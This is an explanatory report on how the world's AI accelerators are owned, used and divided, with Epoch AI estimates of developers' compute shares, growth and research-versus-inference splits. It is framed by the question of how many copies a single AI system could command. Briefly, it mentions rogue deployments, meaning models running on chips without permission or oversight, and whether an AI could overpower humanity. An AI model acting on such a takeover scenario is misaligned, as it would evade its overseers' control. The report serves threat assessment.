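# How the world's AI chips are divided, and how large a share one AI system could command

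## What does it mean to hold a share of the world's AI chips?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Most of that arithmetic is the multiplication of matrices, which are large grids of numbers, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. A general-purpose processor can do the same arithmetic, but far more slowly. Google's first in-house accelerator ran neural networks at 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor. The most common accelerators today are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). According to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by the research institute Epoch AI, they make up over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips make up much of the rest. Much of what the public knows about who holds these chips comes from Epoch AI's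 estimates.

A trained model can run in many copies at once, but each copy takes up accelerator time. Some people argue that an AI system could therefore never run enough copies of itself to overpower humanity, because other companies and their customers already use and pay for the chips. Epoch AI has estimated that nearly 2 billion AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could soon exist, as Stewart reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), though that is an upper bound and assumes that the agents run on cheap models. This world total does not show how many agents could belong to one system, which depends on who holds the chips and how easily the chips could be switched to another use.

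### What the chips do

Developers use AI chips mainly for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. A large training run can use thousands of chips at once. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Experiments are mostly smaller runs that test designs and training methods before researchers commit to a large run. Inference means running the finished model to produce output for paying customers or the developer's own staff.

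The same chip can usually do all of this work, though not equally well. A developer can move chips from one job to another, so the number running inference on a given day depends on business decisions as much as on the hardware.

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and the industry measures inference by counting them. An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model with its own task. Instances can share chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model that anyone can download. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and calls for 1,000 tokens of output.

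The chips first process the whole input in parallel, a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. In the second stage, decoding, the model produces its output one token at a time, and the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so each decoding step takes at least 0.87 milliseconds, however little arithmetic it requires.

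One reading of the parameters can serve every request in progress, and this is where the economy lies. An extra request adds its own arithmetic and a reading of its own stored context, which comes to about 265 megabytes per step. For a batch of B requests, memory traffic takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds in all, and arithmetic about 1.5B milliseconds. The two can overlap if the chips start on the next batch's input while they wait for memory, so the batch takes as long as the slower of them:

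time for the batch = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds

A single request would occupy the rack for about 870 milliseconds. A batch of 869 requests takes about 1,300 milliseconds, only one and a half times as long. In larger batches, the speed of the rack's arithmetic is the limit, and adding requests only makes the whole batch take longer.

Chips in real racks fall short of their rated performance. When Epoch AI fitted its model to benchmark runs, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out of memory). The length of the input matters even more. At 25,000 tokens, one of the lengths that Epoch AI uses to represent agents, the most efficient batch shrinks from 869 requests to 130, or from about twelve per chip to fewer than two. Estimating how many copies a given number of chips can run therefore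 requires specifying the model, the length of its inputs and the speed at which each copy has to run.

### The H100-equivalent

Companies hold chips of many makes and ages, and a plain count would treat an old chip as the equal of a new one several times as fast. Epoch AI therefore converts every fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit based on the chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024:

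H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The divisor is the H100's own rating. "8-bit" means that each number takes up eight binary digits, which is coarse by the standards of scientific computing but precise enough for much of AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says it uses 8-bit speed because 8-bit formats are now in wide use both for inference and for training at the major developers. If a chip does not support these formats, Epoch AI uses the chip's 16-bit speed instead.

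One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion operations per second, equals about 0.66 H100e, and the A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, equals about 0.32.

These are ratings on paper, and they suit training better than inference. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, so Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate there. Decoding speed, as the rack example shows, depends mostly on memory, which the formula leaves out. Nvidia's GB300 rack can do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200 rack but has the same memory bandwidth. A job limited by bandwidth would run no faster on the GB300, although the GB300's larger memory can hold more requests at once. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) models inference speed with four hardware inputs: arithmetic speed (the only one included in the H100e),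 memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay when chips synchronize with one another.

Epoch AI has since built the Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) presents in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents, measured by the index, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An H100e of recently added chips therefore does more inference, on average, than an H100e of older ones. A company whose fleet is newer than its rivals' probably holds a larger share of the world's inference capacity than its H100e total suggests. Epoch AI's figures for individual developers are still in H100e, so comparisons between them have this error.

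### Owning, renting, using and controlling

Epoch AI publishes one dataset on the companies that own AI chips, announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and another on the developers that use them, *AI Chip Users* (2026). The two datasets show the same chips divided very differently.

In Indiana, for example, Amazon has built a data center campus of Trainium2 chips as part of Project Rainier. Amazon owns the chips, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents them to run its models. A table of owners would list the campus under Amazon and a table of users would list it under Anthropic, so adding the tables together would count each chip twice. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 700,000 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. The number is uncertain even for a site this well known. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025)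 forecast that a million Trainium2 chips would be online there by early January 2026, in line with a claim by Amazon.

Control is the power to decide what a chip does next, and a company can use a chip without fully controlling it. When Anthropic rents chips directly, it can switch them from answering customers' requests to doing research. It may not be able to do this when a cloud company offers Claude through its own service, even though Anthropic pays for those chips too. Epoch AI says its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic could change by 10 to 25% depending on how it counts such arrangements. The owner of a data center also has some control, since it can cut the power to machines whose work it does not direct.

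The number of chips a company owns can also overstate what its AI laboratory can use. Google probably owns more AI computing power than any other firm, but its laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use the chips that Google rents to outsiders or assigns to its other products. In a rogue deployment, copies of a model would run without the permission or oversight of those responsible for it, and so would use chips without any right to them.

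### Choosing the denominator

A percentage share means little without a stated numerator, denominator and date. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the easiest example because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses that disclosure to estimate OpenAI's fleet at about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

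The world total is harder to estimate because buyers need time to install the chips they receive. Chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million H100e were in operation by then if installation lags sales by one quarter, or about 12 million if it lags by two.

There is no good figure for the number of chips running inference. The best available estimate is a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte, cited second-hand from VoxBooster's *AI Chips Statistics 2026*, that inference would take two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from one-third in 2023. Two-thirds of the 16 million installed H100e would be about 10.7 million. To calculate a share of that total, the numerator must also include only computing power used for inference, which was only about half of OpenAI's in 2025.

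| Denominator, end of 2025 | World total (H100e) | OpenAI's part (H100e) | OpenAI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips sold | 20 million | 1.74 million | 9% |
| Chips installed, one-quarter lag | 16 million | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Chips installed, two-quarter lag | 12 million | 1.74 million | 15% |
| Chips used for inference (rough) | 10.7 million | 0.87 million | 8% |

The same fleet on the same day can come to anything from 8% to 15% of the world's chips. Uncertainty about OpenAI's fleet widens the range across the first three rows to between 6% and 18%. Mistakenly dividing the whole fleet by the world's inference chips alone would give 16%, double the figure in the last row.

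The number of installed chips is the best denominator for estimating how many copies of a model could run. It excludes chips awaiting installation, which can't run anything yet. Unlike a count of inference chips, it includes chips that are training models this week but could run copies next week.

Epoch AI's totals cover accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei but omit the smaller numbers of chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which makes every company's share look slightly too big. The totals also don't subtract chips that have gone out of service, which causes an error in the opposite direction. Both errors are probably small compared with the uncertainty in the sales estimates, most of which have 90% ranges that span a factor of about two.

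The date matters because the stock grows so fast. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, and Li reports 2.6-fold growth for the latest year. At either rate, a company that bought no chips for a year would lose more than 60% of its share, even if all its existing chips kept running. OpenAI had to roughly triple its fleet in 2025 to keep its share, and Epoch AI estimates that it quadrupled the fleet.

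## Who owns and who uses the chips, and is use concentrating?

About 20 million H100e of AI chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and the total has probably roughly doubled since. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The last quarter of 2025 added about 4 million H100e. On that trend, the first three quarters of 2026 would have added about 5, 6.3 and 8 million, bringing the total to about 39 million by the end of September. Applying Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth in a year to the 16 million sold by September 2025 gives a similar total, about 42 million.

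Both totals are extrapolations, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* directly estimates one part of the supply. It estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. Overall growth is much slower than in 2023, when quarterly additions rose about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

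Most of the shares below are for December 2025, because no estimates of who uses the chips in late 2026 are as detailed.

### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of them in its own TPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million.

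Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and Epoch AI found that the Chinese share had fallen over time. That figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts these at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's total. Epoch AI also estimates from customs records that, regardless of who owns it, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

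The hyperscalers' combined share is better supported than the split among them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies, and adjusts the result slightly if a company's capital spending suggests a different figure.

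Epoch AI sometimes revises these estimates substantially. According to its *Changelog*, it cut its figure for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its volumes. That removed about 0.7 million H100e, or 3–4% of the world total. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36% after adopting a new model of Google's production. Revisions of this size wouldn't change the general picture of ownership, but they could easily change a single company's share by a few percentage points.

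According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the three main things owners do with their chips are rent them to other companies, supply their own AI laboratories, and run AI inside products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI does not know which of these uses takes the most chips. Microsoft also rents chips from neoclouds (smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips) and then rents them to its own customers. Meta owns more chips than OpenAI uses, but it also rents some from Google and the neocloud CoreWeave.

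### The five largest users

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five frontier developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column shows each median estimate divided by 16 million H100e, the higher of the two estimates of the computing power in operation.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of 16 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
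| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of 16 million, 31% of the 20 million sold, or 51% of 12 million, the lower estimate of the number in operation. It's unclear whether these developers used more than half of the world's working AI chips, although less than half seems more likely.

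The ranking is also uncertain, and Google DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI. Google DeepMind's range is the widest because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and everything else. The same problem affects the figure for Meta. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centers in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Together, the five would have 27% of the 16 million if every estimate were at the bottom of its range, and 55% if every estimate were at the top. The true figure is probably well inside those limits, because all five estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

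All five developers are American. Epoch AI believes they had the most computing power of any developers in 2025 and 2026, but says it knows the American industry best. It has little information about Microsoft's and Amazon's in-house laboratories, which could be large given the size of the two companies.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI hasn't published how many chips it has. By its own figures, the electrical capacity of the data centers it rents roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) when 2023 ended to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW a year after that. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

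Converting OpenAI's gigawatt figure into H100e depends on whether it covers only the computing equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that it covers computing equipment only, partly because the other reading implies a surprisingly small fleet of just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI also allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's number. Its median estimate for the computing equipment is 1,950 megawatts (MW), with a 90% range of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

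Epoch AI then has to guess which chips used that power. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity on long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow for installation. OpenAI added about 1.3 GW in 2025, more than two-thirds of its total, so the mix for that year affects the estimate most.

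Newer chips do much more work per watt. An H100, together with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,453 watts, so one megawatt can run 688 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e:

H100e per megawatt of GB200s = (1,000,000 ÷ 2,090) × 2.53 ≈ 1,210

OpenAI's 1,950 MW would power 1.34 million H100e if all its chips were H100s, and 2.36 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch AI's estimate of the actual mix gives 1.74 million, or about 890 H100e per megawatt. If chips took longer to install than assumed, the fleet would have had fewer Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, and the total would be lower.

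Epoch AI checks this against OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending was rising throughout the year, so the check needs the rate at the end of December, not the annual total:

H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

If spending grew at a steady exponential rate, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The median corresponds to a price of roughly $1.70 per H100e-hour.

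The two medians differ by only 6%, even though one is based on power and the other on spending, which is fairly good evidence that the estimate is about right. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart (384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending), though their ranges overlap. Nvidia's annual report provides a weak outside check. It says that an "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue through Nvidia's cloud customers. OpenAI's estimated fleet would be about 13% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by then. That share is consistent with a "meaningful amount", but the phrase is too vague to rule out a fleet half or twice the size.

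The figure for Anthropic is less reliable, in part because it comes from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many of Amazon's and Google's chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. OpenAI's figure could also be wrong. Amazon's Project Rainier campus, together with a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably uses, supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100e. This is a lower bound on Anthropic's total, since it excludes the company's Nvidia chips and TPUs. The mix of chips is also uncertain but matters less, since raising Trainium2's assumed share of the fleet from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

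### What the other chips do

If 16 million H100e were in operation, nearly 10 million were used for something other than these five developers' work. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but much of this computing power probably goes to recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and advertisements people see. Many of these systems are now large transformers, the same kind of neural network that language models use. Outside analysts estimated that recommender systems took about half of Meta's AI computing power in mid-2025. Google also uses its chips for recommendations and for features such as the AI summaries in its search results.

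Language models take up part of the remainder. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and this may use up to 5% of the world's AI computing power. Many smaller developers train and serve their own models, and anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's. Chinese developers use the chips Chinese companies own, and some rent more abroad. Other chips generate images, audio and video, or run models for biology and robotics.

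These chips are in use, and some would be expensive to take from their current users. Google and Meta both credit AI with recent growth in their advertising businesses, so neither has much reason to give up its recommender systems unless another use pays better. A company that rents a few hundred chips to run an open-weight model could lose them more easily, because a richer customer can outbid it when its contract ends.

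### Is use concentrating?

Use of AI chips became more concentrated in 2025. OpenAI's use grew from about 386,000 H100e to 1.74 million during the year, and Anthropic's grew from about 209,000 to 1.19 million, while the world's stock roughly tripled. If the installed part of that stock also tripled, the two companies' combined share rose from about 11% to 18%.

To see how long that could continue, Epoch AI supposes that the two start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their fleets each year while the world stock triples:

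share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share grows by a third each year, so it doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the formula breaks down in the sixth year, when it gives a share above 100%. The result also depends heavily on the two growth rates. The table shows when the two companies would reach half, starting from 18% at the end of 2025.

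| OpenAI and Anthropic's yearly growth | World's yearly growth | They reach 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | Mid-2029 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | Spring 2028 |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | Early 2033 |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | Never |

The newest figure for the world is the 2.6-fold growth that Li found, while the newest figures for the two developers measure spending rather than chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that OpenAI's spending on computing power is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate threefold growth in spending would buy nearly fourfold growth in computing power. In 2026, however, rental prices rose by about 30%, so some of the extra money may have paid for higher prices rather than more chips.

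Estimates of Anthropic's share of the world's chips depend heavily on the price it is assumed to pay for computing. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, Epoch AI's median price for Anthropic in 2024, that would rent 2.3 million H100e. But Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that Anthropic was then paying only about $1.03, and at that price the same money would rent 4.4 million. The world had roughly 31 million H100e installed by the end of September, assuming the sales trend above and a one-quarter delay between sale and installation. Anthropic's share would therefore be between 7.5%, about the same as at the end of 2025, and 14%, almost double. Its spending has clearly risen steeply, but it is much harder to tell whether its share of the chips has risen as fast.

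Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects rapid concentration. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), he argues that the two developers will outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. A megawatt of computing power costs them about $10 million to $15 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt.

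Patel says OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about a third of the computing power that comes online in 2026. If the installed stock grows 2.6-fold during the year, from 16 million H100e to about 42 million, a third of the additions is 8.5 million. The two companies' combined stock would then grow from about 3 million to about 11.5 million, or 28% of the world total. This increase is almost exactly the fourfold growth Epoch AI had expected.

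If the two companies kept getting only a third of new chips, though, they would never hold a majority. If the world's stock keeps growing at the same rate, they would need about 54% of the chips added in 2027 and 2028 to hold half the stock at the end of 2028, or 64% of those added in 2027 to hold half a year earlier. Patel's forecast is about "usable" computing power, which may exclude some older chips, and that would make half easier to reach. Even so, for the forecast to come true, the two companies' share of new chips would have to rise very quickly from a third to more than half.

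They have the revenue to try. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined revenue, extrapolated to a full year, rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. SpaceXAI, which has a frontier model of its own, has already transferred much of its computing power to a competitor, Anthropic. It agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was about half of the computing power SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

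### What they have promised to buy

Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed contracts for far more capacity than they now use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's commitments at $517 billion, a count by the news site The Information, and OpenAI's at $750 billion. The total of $1.27 trillion would pay for about 19 GW for five years at $13 million per megawatt-year, which is in the middle of Patel's range. The two companies had a combined 3.3 GW at the end of 2025.

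Statements by Broadcom, which makes chips for both companies, suggest a similar scale. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom's finance chief said that the company and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would enable more than 20 GW of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. One of the larger known parts is about 3.5 GW of Google TPUs for Anthropic, starting in 2027. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes this as Anthropic's biggest commitment up to April 2026.

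The Broadcom plan's 20 GW by itself falls well short of the majority that Patel's forecast requires, unless the world's stock of chips grows more slowly than it has so far. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world would have about 280 million H100e installed at the end of 2028, and half of that is 140 million. To fit 140 million H100e into 20 GW, chips would have to deliver nearly six times as much computing power per watt as the GB200. That is a lot to expect in three years, since leading chips have been getting about 40% more efficient each year. The two companies also buy capacity that doesn't depend on Broadcom, from Nvidia's cloud customers and from Amazon, and they could sign more contracts.

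Committed capacity is also less certain than delivered capacity. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* reports that, according to Broadcom's securities filing, Anthropic can use the 3.5 GW only if it continues to do well commercially. If demand for its models fell, the capacity could go to someone else.

### Money, chips and reluctant sellers

A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost as high as $50 billion. Twenty gigawatts would therefore cost between $760 billion and $1 trillion, several times the two developers' combined annual revenue.

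AI companies don't have to pay for all their computing power in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply. The largest piece is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Lenders charge 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such protection, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Google gives similar support to the leases on five data centers, which account for another $15.2 billion.

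Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth. The evidence supports that for the next gigawatt or two, but it is much thinner for 20 GW, because most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's. Repeating the arrangement 20 times would expose Broadcom to as much as $580 billion of losses, minus whatever the developers had already repaid. The hyperscalers are also under strain. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from three neoclouds, calls capital rather than chips the main bottleneck. Neoclouds have less cash than the hyperscalers and would feel a shortage sooner, so tight financing might concentrate ownership even as it slowed overall growth.

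Supply bottlenecks limit how many AI chips exist, but they don't stop any one buyer from taking a larger share. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. High-bandwidth memory comes mostly from three manufacturers, and Epoch AI thinks its supply was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. A shortage may even help the developers who can pay the most.

Supply limits how long those developers can outgrow everyone else. Once they take most of the new chips, their fleets can't grow much faster than the world's. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already close to $1 trillion. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

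The biggest obstacle to a majority may be that some companies want to keep the chips they own. Google and Meta have about a third of the world's AI computing power between them, and both use it for frontier laboratories and profitable advertising systems. If they kept all of it, OpenAI and Anthropic would need three-quarters of the rest to reach half of the world total. Google, at least, already rents TPUs to Anthropic and helps finance the data centers that will hold more of them. How many more it will supply probably depends on whether renting chips to a competitor remains more profitable than using them itself.

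Even if Patel is right, two competing companies would share that majority. If they had exactly half of the world's chips between them, equal shares would give each company 25%. OpenAI would have about 30% if it kept its end-of-2025 lead over Anthropic.

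## How does a developer divide its chips?

A developer with a quarter of the world's AI chips would still have to divide them among several kinds of work. Some chips would serve customers, and others would run the agents that staff across the company now use. Researchers also need chips for training runs, experiments and generating text to train later models. These uses compete because the number of chips is largely fixed in the short run. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It can rent more at short notice, but at well above its long-term prices. Anthropic spent $5 billion on such short-notice capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

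### Research and customers

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI estimated the split from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion for research computing, a cost it was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would make the full cost for 2024 $2 billion. Training and research computing together would then come to $5 billion, or 74% of the total. If the period was four years, they would come to $7 billion, and their share would be only slightly higher, at 80%.

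The figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. The inference figure still fits OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion, because it would leave a plausible margin of about 50%. The inference figure probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

In 2025 computing spending shifted towards serving customers. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research computing that year at about $8 billion, half of its computing bill. OpenAI's research spending had grown by 60%, while its inference spending had more than quadrupled. For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. It derives the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. The same dataset covers MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

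| Developer and period | Research | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

Z.ai's split is so lopsided because it did little business. Its revenue for the half-year was $27 million, and it spent $183 million on research computing.

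Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October 2026, does not include a split for 2026. In the second quarter, the company spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion of revenue (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But it did not disclose how many tokens it processed, what they cost, or how much of its contracted capacity was in use.

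Outside estimates of Anthropic's profit margin allow a rough calculation. According to R&D World, SemiAnalysis estimated in May that Anthropic's gross margin on inference was above 70%, and later that the margin on one model, Opus 4.8, was above 85%.

cost of serving customers = revenue × (1 − gross margin)

Serving customers cost $3.5 billion in the second quarter, or 62% of the computing bill, if the margin was 70%, and $1.7 billion, or 31%, if it was 85%. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and computing costs of $9.9 billion, so the same margins would put the share at 52% and 26%. But margins may have been lower that quarter, because half of the computing bill went on the expensive short-term capacity. An even split is still a reasonable assumption for 2026, but the true share for customers could be from about 30% to 60%.

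### Final runs and experiments

A final training run produces the version of a model that the developer releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only about $500 million on the final runs of models it released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025, or about a tenth of its research computing. Most of that was probably for one model, GPT-4.5, whose cost Epoch AI estimated from the size of the cluster and the length of the run:

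cost = chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It assumed a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100 per hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million. The low values together give $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion.

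For the other models, Epoch AI started from the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, would take about 19 million H100-hours at 30% utilization, meaning that the run achieves 30% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. At $2 per H100-hour, it would cost about $37 million.

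The other nine-tenths of the research money paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that a model writes), basic research, and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at the two Chinese companies. Final runs took about 23% of research computing at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models.

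Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits this but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether they were right. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that OpenAI's 2024 figure was a fluke.

A training run that uses a tenth of a year's research spending can still occupy much of the developer's fleet while it lasts. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If the fleet grew steadily, it had reached around 200,000 by the summer of 2024, when GPT-4.5 was probably in training, and the training cluster would have been between a fifth and a half of the fleet. By the end of 2025, even 100,000 H100s would have been only 6% of OpenAI's fleet.

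### Training that consists largely of inference

Reinforcement learning (RL) has made the distinction between training and inference less clear. In RL, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem with tests that the program must pass. A grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. The chips run many copies of the model at once, and each copy writes its answer token by token, often over many steps and with software tools.

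RL uses chips less efficiently than training on existing text does. Denain and Wu assume that training on existing text achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. For RL, they assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At the middle values of these ranges, each arithmetic operation takes two to seven times as much chip time in RL as in training on existing text.

RL used to use too little computing for this to matter. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers once used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, which covers all the training that follows. Around September 2024, new methods made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training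 could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind. By one estimate, developers were increasing the computing used for the new post-training tenfold every four months, a pace Epoch AI thought could not last much more than another year.

Synthetic data is similarly hard to classify. When a large model writes training material for a smaller one, it is running inference for the purpose of research. Epoch AI notes that it is also unclear whether to count the large model's own training towards the cost of the small one. However this work is classified, the research half of a fleet also runs copies of models, possibly in very large numbers.

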